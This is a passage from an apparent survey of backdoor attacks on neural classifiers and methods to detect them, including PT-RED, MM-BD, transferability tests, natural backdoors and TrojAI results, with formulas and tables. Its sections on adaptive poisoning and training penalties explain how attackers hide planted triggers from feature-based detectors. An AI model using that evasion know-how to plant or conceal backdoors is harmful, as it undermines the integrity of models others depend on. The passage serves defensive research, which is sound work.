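Combining the two formulas gives p = 1 − G_t(r_t,max)^(K(K−1)), which has the same form as PT-RED's p-value and differs only in the scores used to fit G. In a clean network, leaving out a whole class removes large and small scores alike, so the fit needs no condition. A small bias remains because the class with the smallest p-value usually contains the largest score. In the exponential example, this bias raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 7%.

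The researchers applied this test to the training images, some of which may be poisoned, rather than to a finished classifier. The search is for a small change that moves images of class s to class t when the defender adds it, and moves images out of class t when the defender subtracts it. Subtracting the trigger from a doctored automobile image labelled "truck" should restore the prediction "automobile", while genuine truck images should still be classified as trucks.

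The tests covered 18 attacks on CIFAR-10, each with a wide and a compact network. Cluster impurity had failed on the wide network in all 18. The method detected all 36 attacked networks and identified the correct target class each time, with one false alarm among 12 clean networks. The defender can then subtract the estimated trigger from each image labelled with the suspected target class and delete the images whose predicted class changes. This removed between 83% and 100% of the poisoned images and at most 20.9% of the clean images in the target class. After retraining, no attack succeeded more than 4.9% of the time.

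### More than one target class

Both ways of choosing the scores assume there is only one target class. Suppose a ten-class network has two target classes, each with nine attacked pairs that score 10, while the other 72 scores average 1. PT-RED sets aside nine of the inflated scores but keeps the other nine in the fit, which raises the fitted mean to about 2.1 and the p-value to about 0.5. Leaving out one class at a time gives a p-value of about 0.46, because the null for each target includes the inflated scores of the other. A defender could set aside more scores to guard against several targets, but that would leave fewer scores for the fit, and those would lie further from the tail.

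A single target class can also cause errors if a method leaves too few scores out of the fit. *L-RED* keeps one score per target class, leaves out only the largest, and fits an ordinary Gamma distribution to the other K − 1. Leaving out one score is enough for one target, since all the sources contribute to that score. But doing so without a correction makes the null too narrow. If ten class scores followed an exponential distribution, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% would in fact be about 15%.

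In practice, the attacked scores were often so extreme that this hardly mattered. Xiang and colleagues used *L-RED* with eight clean images per class and detected all 60 attacks on CIFAR-10, with no false alarms on ten clean networks. They also tested one attacked and one clean network on each of four other datasets. The attacked networks had p-values of at most 8.4 × 10⁻⁷, while the clean ones had 0.30, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.55.

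When a method instead calculates one score per source class, collateral damage can inflate several scores at once. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks Against Point Cloud Classifiers*, Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2021) faced this problem with classifiers that recognise objects from sets of 3D points, such as those measured by a car's laser scanner. The attacker inserts a few points at a fixed position near the object. In the real world, these points could come from a ball carried by a pedestrian.

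For each possible source class, their method searches for the nearest position at which one extra point makes at least 90% of the clean objects change class. The most common new class counts as that source's vote for the target. The researchers search by source because, for many pairs of classes, no nearby point will move objects from one to the other. The result is K scores and K votes. To fit the null, the method leaves out the largest score and every other score whose source voted for the same target. If it leaves out J scores, the p-value is

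p = 1 − G(r_max)^(K−J)

Strictly, the exponent for the largest of K scores should be K. The difference is small when J is 2 and K is 40, as in one attack the researchers examined.

Distance alone is a poor score for point clouds. Some clean classifiers have what the researchers call intrinsic backdoors, which are positions near one class of objects where an extra point makes the classifier confuse them with a similar class. Such a position usually lies close to the objects of the target class too, and the best position varies from object to object. An attacker's position is the same for every object. The researchers therefore combined three quantities:

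r = w × r_t / r_s

Here r_s is the average distance from the common position to the objects of the source class, and r_t is the average distance to those of the target class. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is larger when the common position agrees with the best position for each object individually. The score is large only if the common position is near the source objects, far from the target objects and consistent across objects.

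The researchers tested nine attacked classifiers and nine clean ones on ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer models of objects in 40 categories. They used ten clean objects per class for detection. With θ = 0.05, the combined score detected eight attacks, identified the right target for each, and raised no false alarms. The attack it missed had a p-value of 0.054. With 1/r_s alone as the score, the same test detected seven attacks but flagged four of the nine clean classifiers. A defender can use the null distribution to recognize an unusual score, but an intrinsic backdoor can also produce one, so the score itself has to distinguish intrinsic backdoors from attacks.

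### Too few classes

Fitting a null distribution to a network's own scores requires enough classes. PT-RED keeps (K − 1)² scores, which is 81 for ten classes, 16 for five and 4 for three. With two classes there are only two scores, and after setting aside the larger, PT-RED would have to fit a distribution to a single number. Many useful classifiers have only two classes, such as those that decide whether a scan shows a disease. Either class, or both at once, can be a target.

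*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* tests each class separately instead of comparing classes with one another. Its statistic, expected transferability (ET), measures whether the smallest change that makes the network misclassify one image also works on other images of the same class. In a clean network, two images of automobiles usually need different changes, so the change that works on one usually fails on the other. In a backdoored network, the trigger is a small change that works on both.

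Take two random images X and Y from the same class. Let P_both be the probability that the change found for each one also works on the other, and P_neither the probability that neither does. In all remaining cases, the change transfers in one direction only, and by symmetry each direction is equally likely. The probability that the change found for X works on Y is therefore

ET = P_both + ½ × (1 − P_both − P_neither) = ½ + ½ × (P_both − P_neither)

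ET is above one half exactly when mutual transfer is more likely than no transfer at all. If mutual transfer has probability 0.05 and no transfer has probability 0.70, ET is 0.175. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.02, ET is 0.94. The detector marks a class as a target when the ET of the images outside that class is above one half.

The formula holds for any classifier, but the claim that clean networks stay below one half is mostly empirical. The researchers prove it only for a simplified problem with a linear classifier. To support the general case, they took one clean network from each of six datasets and compared the smallest change that worked on both images in a pair with the smallest that worked on each image alone. For most pairs, the joint change was larger than either separate one. For attacks, they prove that ET equals 1 if the trigger works on every image and is no larger than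 the amount by which the search may overshoot the smallest possible change.

To estimate ET, the detector searches for a small change to each clean image that makes the network misclassify it. One image can have several such changes, so the detector repeats the search from new random starting points and lists every other image that any of these changes also makes the network misclassify. It stops when four further attempts add nothing to the list. The estimate of ET is the share of the other images that appear on each list, averaged over all the lists.

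The experiments used 145 two-class problems built from six image datasets, with 20 clean images per class. One version of the detector searched for additive changes and the other for patches.

| Version | Attacked networks with every target found | Clean networks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Additive changes | 136 of 145 | 145 of 145 |
| Patches | 103 of 105 | 131 of 145 |

The threshold was one half throughout. The size of the change, which PT-RED uses, and the size of the mask, which Neural Cleanse uses, also separated target classes from the rest within each dataset, but the right threshold varied between datasets. For example, masks were larger for 96-pixel images than for 32-pixel ones. A defender without clean networks for the same task would not know where to set the threshold.

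However, the fixed threshold does not control the false-alarm rate, and the defender has no significance level to adjust to lower that rate predictably. The researchers suggest running both versions together because the defender does not know what kind of trigger to expect. Together, they would have raised false alarms on 14 of these 145 clean networks (9.7%), all from the patch version.

Because ET is computed separately for each class, multiple target classes do not interfere with each other. The researchers also tested networks with more classes. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, the highest ET of any class was between 0.65 and 0.99 in the nine networks with one, two or three backdoors, and at most 0.27 in the three clean networks.

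With more than two classes, the detector pools the images of all classes except the suspected target. This brings back the assumption, which PT-RED had avoided, that the trigger works on most of the other classes. If a trigger works on a share q of the pooled images and no other change transfers, both images must come from that share, so ET is about q² and exceeds one half only if q is above 0.71. In a ten-class problem, the trigger would have to work on about seven of the nine other classes, through the attacker's choice or through collateral damage. The detector would miss an attack from "automobile" to "truck" with little collateral damage.

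### The source class of a single image

All these detectors name at most one source class for the whole network, and collateral damage can make that answer wrong. Once the classifier is in use, the defender has the easier task of identifying the true class of a particular triggered image. *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) does this with density estimates in feature space, starting from the suspected target class t and the estimated trigger that PT-RED or Neural Cleanse produces.

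The estimated trigger can look unlike the attacker's, so searching for it in the pixels of an incoming image is unreliable. But the two triggers should activate much the same neurons in the layer just before the class scores. The method therefore records that layer's features for the clean images of class t, and for the clean images of every other class with the estimated trigger added. It rescales the features to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then fits a separate Gaussian mixture model to each class. This gives, for example, one density for genuine trucks, one for automobiles with the trigger and one for ships with the trigger.

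When the network classifies a new image as t, the method calculates how probable the image's features are under each of these densities. If the density for genuine t images gives the highest value, the method accepts the prediction. Otherwise it rejects the prediction and names the class whose density fits best. Comparing the densities directly requires no null distribution or threshold, but the densities would be useless if the earlier detector missed the attack or named the wrong target.

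Li and colleagues tested six attacks on CIFAR-10 with 100 clean images per class. The triggers were a faint chessboard, a single bright pixel and a small white box. As a baseline for identifying the source class, they used the repair method of Neural Cleanse, which continues training the network on clean images, adding the estimated trigger to some but keeping their correct labels. They took the repaired network's prediction for a triggered image as that image's source class.

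| Trigger | Source classes | Triggered images caught | Correct source, densities | Correct source, repaired network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 1 | 99.2% | 83.9% | 94.4% |
| Chessboard | 9 | 99.97% | 69.5% | 87.7% |
| Single pixel | 1 | 98.1% | 77.3% | 88.3% |
| Single pixel | 9 | 94.5% | 63.2% | 89.6% |
| White box | 1 | 98.5% | 86.1% | 86.7% |
| White box | 9 | 99.9% | 89.5% | 80.9% |

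The method rejected no clean images of the target class in these tests. Its source-class accuracy was lower than the repaired network's in five of the six attacks, but the repair needed 10% of the original training set, which a defender in this situation would not normally have. The repair was also hard to tune. For the white box with nine source classes, its accuracy ranged from 11% to 81% depending on the learning rate, and the table gives the best result.

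Detecting a triggered image is easier than finding its source class, because detection only requires distinguishing the image from genuine images of the target class. The trigger's effect on the features makes that difference large, but it also makes triggered images from different classes resemble one another. Li and colleagues' results with a convolutional layer further from the output support this explanation. They still caught more than 98% of triggered images in every attack, but their accuracy in identifying the source class fell from 69.5% to 49.3% for the chessboard trigger with nine source classes.

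Results on other datasets were mixed. Source accuracy was at least 94% on handwritten digits, and 69.5% and 80.4% for two attacks on small pictures of clothing. In a face-recognition task with 20 people, it was 71.9% and 55.1%, and the method rejected 14% of clean images of the target person. That 14% is probably about two photographs, since the researchers had only 20 test images per person and set aside five to fit the densities.

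## 2020–2023: attacks and arguments against separable features

Li and colleagues could pick out triggered images because those images had different features from genuine images of the target class. Every method that filters training images relies on a similar difference. From 2019 on, several groups tried to build attacks that avoid it, and they largely succeeded.

### What the assumption says

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, gave latent separability a precise form. The defender trains a network on the suspect data in the usual way and collects, for each label c, the feature vectors f(x) of the training images with that label:

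H_c = { f(x) : x has the label c }

The assumption is that H_t, the set for the target class, forms two separate clusters, one poisoned and one clean, while the set for every other class forms one. If the poisoned images have no cluster of their own, a detector cannot remove them, and if clean classes also form several clusters, it raises false alarms.

Spectral signatures, activation clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE all depend on the assumption that poisoned and clean images have separable features. Cluster impurity and CCA-UD depend on it less because they allow a clean class to have several clusters. Neural Cleanse and PT-RED do not depend on it because they never compare the features of training images.

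Qi and colleagues first checked whether existing attacks satisfy the assumption. They added 150 poisoned images to CIFAR-10 (0.3% of the training set and about 3% of the target class) and trained a small ResNet-20. The six attacks included a patch, a blended picture, triggers computed separately for each image, a clean-label attack and TaCT, the source-specific attack with cover images. In plots of the features, the poisoned images formed a visible group for every attack. SPECTRE removed at least 96% of them in each case, including TaCT, which the SPECTRE paper had not tested.

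However, the groups were not always far apart. The silhouette score of the true grouping was 0.47 for the patch but only 0.26 for the blended picture, and in earlier experiments by Xiang and colleagues, two-means clustering had produced scores that high on clean classes. As a result, activation clustering and SCAn removed none of the blended images. On the German traffic signs, SPECTRE removed every poisoned image in a patch attack but none in three other ordinary attacks, including TaCT. SPECTRE deletes images from only one class, so it probably chose the wrong class in those three attacks.

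### Attacks that suppress the separation

Two explanations for the separation guided the design of the new attacks. Tran and colleagues had already proposed the first, that training amplifies the trigger's signal. The second is that the network learns the backdoor as a shortcut unrelated to its main task, and nothing in training pushes it to represent the two tasks similarly.

Qi and colleagues designed attacks that undermine both conditions and require control of only the poisoned images. Under these attacks, the network can no longer fit its training data by responding to the trigger alone, so its features for a poisoned image mix the trigger with the image's ordinary content. The features of poisoned images therefore lack a strong common direction and scatter among those of the target class's clean images. The silhouette scores fell to 0.11 and 0.09.

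The table compares two ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10 with their adaptive counterparts, all with 150 mislabelled images. The first four rows give the share of those images that each detector removed.

| | Blended picture | Blended, adaptive | Patch | Patch, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 53.8% | 13.3% | 98.0% | 10.0% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0% | 0% | 99.1% | 0% |
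| SPECTRE | 96.4% | 6.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Attack success, no defence | 89.0% | 76.5% | 99.9% | 97.5% |
| Attack success after SPECTRE and retraining | 5.7% | 69.0% | 0.8% | 94.8% |

Spectral signatures deleted 4.5% of the images in each class and caught only slightly more of the poison than random deletion would have (about 4.5%). For activation clustering, the researchers used the cluster-size test. Exclusionary reclassification would probably have done no better, because the adaptive attacks are designed to prevent the pure clusters it needs.

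The adaptive patch attack used different patches from the ordinary one, which could have explained part of the gap. The researchers therefore ran a control that used the adaptive attack's patches without trying to hide the features. In this control, SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poisoned images and SCAn removed 92.0%.

The results carried over to other settings, with some exceptions. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, SPECTRE removed all of the poison from the ordinary attacks and none from the adaptive ones. With a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, spectral signatures still caught 53% to 59% of the adaptive poison, while the other three detectors caught none. On traffic signs, spectral signatures caught 74% of the adaptive patch images, but only by discarding a quarter of the clean images.

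When the researchers used the true labels to find the flat boundary in feature space that best separates poisoned from clean images, the two groups still differed, though much less than before. A defender does not have those labels, and it is an open question whether another statistic could find the remaining difference without them. BARBIE, a detector from 2025, measures separability in a way meant to survive such attacks.

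### Attackers who control the training

An attacker who trains the network can shape its features directly. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (Tan and Shokri, 2019) adds a term to the training objective that penalises any detectable difference between the features of triggered and clean images. The network learns to classify both groups as the attacker wants while giving their features the same distribution.

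They put a white square on 5% of the training images and tested two types of network on CIFAR-10 and a German traffic sign dataset. With normal training, spectral signatures left at most 2.4% of the poisoned images in the data, and the attack succeeded at most 1.5% of the time after retraining. With the penalty, 47% to 69% of the poisoned images remained, and the attack succeeded 90% to 97% of the time.

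Spectral signatures may even have done harm here. On the traffic signs, poisoned images made up 46% of the target class, so the method deleted 69% of that class. Random deletion would have left about 31% of the poisoned images, but the method left 54% with one network and 69% with the other.

Activation clustering failed as well. Tan and Shokri measured the clustering with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect split and about 0 for a random one. The index fell from at least 0.98 to between 0.0006 and 0.64. They always deleted the cluster with more poison, which a real defender would have to identify, but the attack still succeeded 74% to 96% of the time after retraining.

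These numbers apply to a defender who computes features with the attacker's own network. A defender who has the training data and is able to retrain could also train the first network, as in the baseline, where both filters worked. The attack is more serious for a defender who receives only a finished network and compares the features of incoming images with those of clean ones.

### What the attacker gives up

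In the defense paper *MM-BD*, Wang and colleagues reply that hiding a backdoor's features requires full control of training, a strong assumption that holds only in a few scenarios, such as when the attacker is an insider or a contractor. That is a fair objection to attacks on data filters, but it has less force when the defender downloads a trained network from a stranger, one of the cases Gu and colleagues considered in 2017.

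The attacks of Qi and colleagues do not need such control, but many of them succeed less often. The blended attack's success rate fell by 12.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by about 32 points, to 60.8%, on the ImageNet subset. The patch attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 63.1% on traffic signs. As the blended attack suppressed the separation more strongly, SPECTRE's removal rate fell from 67% at the weakest setting to zero. At the setting where that rate first reached zero, the attack's success rate had fallen from 89.0% to 74.1%, and stronger suppression lowered it to 56.5%.

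The attacker also has to keep the number of mislabelled images small. With about 1,000, the trigger was common enough that the network learned a strong signal for it anyway, and the detectors' performance began to recover.

Weak backdoors are also harder to find by other methods. Wang and colleagues tested their detector, which doesn't use training images, on clean-label attacks of increasing strength. It found one of ten backdoors when the attack succeeded 11% of the time, six of ten at 65%, and all ten at 94%. An attacker can therefore make a backdoor harder to detect by making it less reliable, and one that works two times out of three could still be useful. The loss of reliability can also be small, since the adaptive patch's success rate fell by only 2.4 points on CIFAR-10.

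A backdoor that evades feature-based detectors can still be found by searching for its trigger. When Qi and colleagues applied Neural Cleanse and its repair step to the adaptive patch attack, the attack's success rate dropped to 2.2%, about the same as for the ordinary patch. Neural Cleanse did little against either version of the blended attack, because the method assumes that triggers are small and the blended trigger covers the whole image.

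### Clean networks that look attacked

Trigger searches have the opposite problem, because they can find a trigger that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a natural backdoor as a weakness in a normally trained network that lets a fixed transformation of the input change the predicted class, even though a person would still see the original class. The intrinsic backdoors that Xiang and colleagues found in point clouds are an example.

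A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one ordinary ImageNet network assign 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. By comparison, a patch that an attacker had planted in another network covered 4.6%. Across 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks, the best natural patch in each worked 88% of the time on average, and never less than 75%. Most other kinds of trigger also had natural counterparts. The exception was the slight warp, which had an average success rate of 31.5%, probably because such distortions rarely occur in ordinary pictures.

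Tao and colleagues trace these weaknesses mainly to the training data. They built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks and tested them on networks with different designs. Most of the triggers still changed the predicted class of more than 70% of images, presumably because the networks had learned the same superficial cues from the same pictures. Filtering out doctored images cannot remove a natural backdoor, because the training data contain none.

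Similar classes also cause false alarms, as Shen and colleagues had found in a clean network from the TrojAI contest. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a clean network from the contest's second round in which two classes of traffic sign differed only in a small symbol. Neural Cleanse and ABS, a scanner that uses the behaviour of individual neurons to narrow its search for triggers, both wrongly reported the network as backdoored.

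A stricter size limit led to far fewer false alarms, but the scanner would miss the larger planted triggers. The polygon triggers planted in that round ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues allowed ABS to look for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean networks.

Their remedy compares what the trigger changes with what distinguishes the two classes. It looks for the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when exchanged between images of the two classes, swap the predictions. It then finds the corresponding set for source images with and without the trigger. If the two sets largely overlap, the method treats the trigger as natural because it consists of ordinary differences between the classes. Adding this check to ABS removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms but led to up to 30% more missed attacks. An attacker could presumably evade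 the check by building a trigger from the target class's own features.

False alarms remained after years of competition. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report on TrojAI, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) took each team's best detector and counted the clean models that at least half of the teams misjudged. The rounds covered text as well as images, and in most of them 4% to 14% of the clean models were misjudged in this way. In the round where Liu and colleagues had found natural backdoors in up to 40% of the clean networks, the count was 2 of 72, so a natural backdoor does not necessarily fool a well-tuned detector. The misjudged models had often undergone stronger adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small malicious changes to its input, but Reese and colleagues did not establish that this caused the errors.

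### Whether a trigger differs from an ordinary feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that backdoored data is difficult to detect in principle. Robust statistics can separate outliers from good data because it assumes something about the good data, for instance that it is roughly normally distributed. Nobody has a comparable description of natural images. Without one, they say, a trigger can't be distinguished from the dataset's other features.

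They support this with two examples from ImageNet. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats without changing the correct labels. A network trained on these pictures was more likely to predict "cat" whenever a hat appeared. A cat in a hat is a plausible photograph, so it is hard to say why a detector should flag it. In the second, they left the training data unchanged, and adding a tennis ball to a picture was enough to make the network predict "tennis ball".

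The examples show that no detector can catch every possible backdoor without extra assumptions, but typical attacks may still be detectable. The hat example depends on correct labels. In a dirty-label attack, an automobile is labeled "truck", which anyone who knows what automobiles look like could find suspicious. That knowledge is also an assumption, because it comes from outside the dataset.

On this view, every existing defence has its own weakness. Detectors based on latent separability fail against adaptive attacks, and those that assume a small trigger fail when the trigger is a larger object, such as a hat. Some defences assume that poisoned images do not help the network classify clean ones, but a clean-label attack can violate this assumption. Others certify that no small group of training images can change a prediction, but they lose accuracy because networks also learn much that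 is useful from small groups of images.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, namely that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the average output of the network on images with a given feature, here the margin of their labelled class, when exactly k of its training images have that feature. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more such image:

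s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If p training images carry the trigger, the assumption is that, for some fraction α between 0 and 1 and some δ > 0,

s_trigger(αp) ≥ s_other(αp) + δ

for every other feature that p images share. The attraction is that the assumption follows the attacker's own goal. A network that has seen no triggered images ignores the trigger, and one that has seen all p obeys it, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to prefer removing the weaker one.

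The argument implies that the margin rises steeply somewhere, but not necessarily at αp. Suppose the margin climbs from −4 to 6 over the first 500 triggered images and then stays flat. With p = 2,500 and α = 0.5, the defender measures the slope at 1,250 images and finds zero. Something similar happened in one of the paper's eight CIFAR-10 experiments, with 5% of the images poisoned. The estimated strength ranked poisoned images above clean ones 60.9% of the time, little better than chance. Training on random subsets of 30% of the data instead of 50% raised this to 99.3%.

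To estimate the strengths, the researchers trained 100,000 networks for each experiment, each on a random subset of the data. They used these networks to fit linear models of how each training image affects the network's output on every other image, then searched for groups of images that strongly reinforce one another. They deleted the 10% of images that appeared most often in such groups (20% in the heavily poisoned case) and retrained. In all eight experiments, accuracy on triggered images was then within one percentage point of accuracy on clean images. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

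Spectral signatures left the backdoor largely intact in several of those experiments. An earlier method, which assumes that training on poisoned images does not help a model classify clean ones, did about as well as the new method in six of the eight experiments, so the new method's advantage is limited to two clean-label attacks. None of the eight attacks tried to weaken the trigger's influence during training. Adaptive attacks do, which makes them the obvious test of an assumption about the trigger's strength.

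### When the defender has only the network

Khaddaj and colleagues write about defenders who hold the training set, but their argument also covers post-training detection. If two collections of pictures are identical, but the cats really wore hats in one and an attacker pasted the hats on in the other, training on either gives the same range of possible networks. No test of the weights can therefore show which collection produced them. The defender's clean images could help by showing that cats rarely wear hats elsewhere, but 10 to 100 images per class are too few to show much about rare features.

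Post-training detectors therefore need assumptions, such as those PT-RED and Neural Cleanse make about trigger size. A p-value cannot replace these assumptions, because a natural backdoor can give a clean network a score that is a true outlier, as the point-cloud tests showed. Natural backdoors can also cause misses, because a planted trigger no longer stands out if many classes have small natural triggers.

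*Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse found a trigger with near-perfect success for CIFAR-10's airplane class, which nobody had poisoned. The trigger looked like an airplane.

Evidence from the TrojAI contest is more favourable to detectors. Reese and colleagues optimised patches against the traffic-sign networks from the contest's eleventh round, matching the size and position of the planted triggers. Some patches optimised on the attacked networks reproduced the planted trigger. Excluding those, no small patch worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost always. The researchers therefore treat natural weaknesses as a different class of vulnerability and conclude that these did not distort the contest's results.

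Tao and colleagues found natural patches that worked more than 90% of the time in half of their 20 CIFAR-10 networks. The contest's networks were adversarially trained to varying degrees, and their patches covered only 5% to 15% of the sign, which may account for much of the difference. Whether a planted trigger stands out thus depends on how the clean network was trained and on what its classes look like. A defender with one suspect network and no clean one for comparison knows little about how training affected it.

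An alarm on a natural backdoor is correct if the defender wants to know whether a stranger could fool the network with a sticker, but false if the defender wants to know whether the supplier tampered with it. Liu and colleagues point out that the remedies also differ, since retraining removes planted backdoors more easily than natural ones. Wang and colleagues say that finding a general way to rule out intrinsic backdoors is an open problem. If the argument about hats is right, any solution will have to assume something about how attackers behave.

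## 2022–2024: class scores that assume no kind of trigger

PT-RED measures a change by its L2 norm, while Neural Cleanse counts the pixels that a patch covers. The difference matters for two of the triggers that Wang and colleagues used to test their detector MM-BD. One brightens every other pixel of a 32 × 32 picture by 3/255 of the full range, in a faint chessboard pattern. The other pastes in a 3 × 3 patch of random colours.

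The chessboard alters 512 pixels and the patch only 9, but the patch makes the larger change by L2 norm. The chessboard has a norm of 0.46, while the patch changes a picture by about 2.1 if the values in the patch and underneath it are both spread evenly over the range. The changes that PT-RED found for unattacked pairs on CIFAR-10 had an average norm of 1.24, so a patch can look larger than normal by this measure.

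Detection also depends on how the trigger changes the image. PT-RED's fixed change matches a pasted patch poorly, and Neural Cleanse's fixed colours cannot imitate a trigger that brightens a pixel by the same amount whatever its original value. But Neural Cleanse does catch some faint overlays, because its mask can be partly transparent.

A defender could run several detectors side by side, as Wang and colleagues did with PT-RED and the neuron-based scanner ABS. The pair found about as many attacks as MM-BD but raised false alarms on a third of the clean CIFAR-10 networks. The alternative is to measure an effect that every successful trigger must have. The trigger has to outweigh the ordinary evidence for the source class, and training the network to allow this may leave a mark on its logits or internal layers.

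### The largest margin a class can reach

MM-BD looks for that mark in the logits. For each class c, it searches for the image with the largest possible margin:

r_c = max over x of [ g_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of g_k(x) ]

The only restriction on x is that its pixel values lie in the allowed range. The search starts from 30 random noise images, adjusts the pixels of each by gradient ascent until the margin stops growing, and keeps the largest margin. It needs no clean images and assumes nothing about the trigger's size or shape.

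Wang and colleagues expect the target class to have a much larger r_c than the others. They argue that the network overfits to the trigger because every poisoned image repeats it, and that this raises the target's logit and lowers all the others. They tested a CIFAR-10 network with a backdoor to "deer" to check that the other logits fall. When they maximised the deer logit without trying to lower the other nine, those nine still fell well below their values in a clean network.

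A simplified model shows why a trigger might need a large margin. Suppose the network is linear, so that g_c(x) = w_c · x, and that every training image has a margin of at least τ for its label. The attacker adds a pattern v to an automobile picture x and labels the result "truck". Writing s for "automobile" and t for "truck", the poisoned image requires

(w_t − w_s) · (x + v) ≥ τ

The original picture, which has the correct label, requires

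(w_s − w_t) · x ≥ τ

Adding the two inequalities removes x:

(w_t − w_s) · v ≥ 2τ

If τ is 3, the network scores "automobile" at least 3 higher than "truck" without the trigger and at least 3 lower with it, so the trigger alone must shift the difference between the two scores by at least 6. For a genuine truck picture, the guaranteed difference in favor of "truck" is only 3.

Both figures are lower bounds, so a genuine truck could still have a larger margin than the trigger. The derivation also covers only additive triggers and compares the target only with the source class. If every other class is a source, the inequality holds against each of them, so v has a full margin of at least 2τ for the target. With a single source, a third class could have a higher logit than both the source and the target.

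However, the bound understates the effect of faint triggers. The chessboard could be 85 times stronger before its pixels reached the limit, and in a linear network the lead of "truck" over "automobile" would grow in proportion, to at least 170τ. Real networks are not linear, so the evidence for MM-BD comes mainly from experiments.

In a small experiment, Wang and colleagues trained networks on two-dimensional points from three classes, with 500 points per class. The attack succeeded 92% of the time when they added 10 poisoned points and 99% of the time when they added 100. The target class had an abnormally large maximum margin in both cases, and the difference was clearer with 100 poisoned points.

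Maximising each class's margin directly avoids false alarms caused by classes that resemble one another, because the search can move away from features they share. Maximising the logit and then computing the margin at that image is simpler, but it causes these false alarms. In a clean network trained on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the image that maximised the "plunger" logit also had a high "drumstick" logit, so the margin for "plunger" was small. When many classes have such a neighbour, the few without one look like outliers.

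### Fitting the null distribution without the largest margin

MM-BD judges the margins much as PT-RED judges its pair scores. It sets aside the largest margin, r_max, fits a Gamma distribution H to the other K − 1, and computes

p = 1 − H(r_max)^(K−1)

If p is below 0.05, the method reports an attack and names the class with the largest margin as the target. It does not identify the source classes.

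Wang and colleagues state that p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for clean networks. This would be true if H were the correct distribution, but they describe fitting H without the largest score and without the condition that PT-RED adds to correct for leaving it out. As with L-RED, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% would become roughly 15% for ten exponentially distributed scores and about 7% for 100.

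The measured rates fit this pattern. MM-BD flagged 4 of 30 clean networks on CIFAR-10, but none of 30 on CIFAR-100 and none of 10 on TinyImageNet. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, four or more false alarms in 30 would occur about 6% of the time, so this count alone is weak evidence of a higher rate. A second tally of the CIFAR-10 networks gives stronger evidence, with a false-alarm rate of 11.3% at thresholds of both 0.05 and 0.02. Correct p-values would have given 2% at the lower threshold. The false alarms disappeared only at a threshold of 0.005, which reduced the detection rate from 91.3% to 82.3%.

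Wang and colleagues attribute the errors to having only nine margins to estimate the null distribution from. So few margins make the fit noisier, but that does not explain why the errors go in one direction. On the German traffic signs, MM-BD flagged 3 of 30 clean networks in one test and 3 of 20 in another. The missing condition should have little effect with 43 classes, and the researchers suspect that uneven class sizes caused these false alarms.

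### Detection rates on four datasets

The main comparison used 30 networks for each attack on CIFAR-10. A detection counted only if the method identified the correct target class. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Trigger | Source classes | Neural Cleanse | PT-RED | MM-BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint chessboard | 1 | 67 | 100 | 87 |
| Faint chessboard | 9 | 100 | 97 | 90 |
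| One brightened pixel | 1 | 57 | 93 | 83 |
| One brightened pixel | 9 | 37 | 100 | 100 |
| Patch of random colours | 1 | 93 | 23 | 90 |
| Patch of random colours | 9 | 97 | 13 | 100 |
| Patch of one colour | 1 | 90 | 17 | 77 |
| Patch of one colour | 9 | 77 | 23 | 100 |
| Blended patch | 1 | 37 | 47 | 87 |
| Blended patch | 9 | 33 | 63 | 100 |
| None (clean network) | – | 57 | 77 | 87 |

PT-RED was better on faint additive triggers, which Xiang and colleagues designed it to detect, but it missed most patches. MM-BD had no comparable weakness. It averaged 98% with nine source classes and 85% with one. This fits the linear argument, because a single source class constrains the trigger's lead over only one rival class.

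The faint chessboard remained the hardest trigger to detect on traffic signs and CIFAR-100. In the main comparison, MM-BD detected 73% of the chessboard attacks on traffic signs and between 87% and 100% of the attacks with three other triggers. In a further test on CIFAR-100, it detected 6 of 10 chessboard attacks and all 40 attacks with the other four triggers. On TinyImageNet, Wang and colleagues tested only the patch of random colours, and MM-BD detected 90% of those attacks. All the attacks on these three datasets had many source classes, so the results do not show how MM-BD performs there against attacks with a single source class.

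The method is also fast because it runs one kind of search per class and processes no clean images. It took 27 seconds on a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 308 for Neural Cleanse and 343 for PT-RED. On TinyImageNet it took about 8 minutes, compared with more than 3 hours for Neural Cleanse.

Two further CIFAR-10 attacks test the claim that the form of the trigger doesn't matter. MM-BD detected all ten networks with a warped trigger and eight of ten with triggers that a generator computed separately for each image. It also correctly classified all ten clean and all ten attacked speech-command networks. It did worse on point clouds, where it detected seven of ten attacks and wrongly flagged two of ten clean networks, probably because of the intrinsic backdoors described earlier.

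### Margins that mislead

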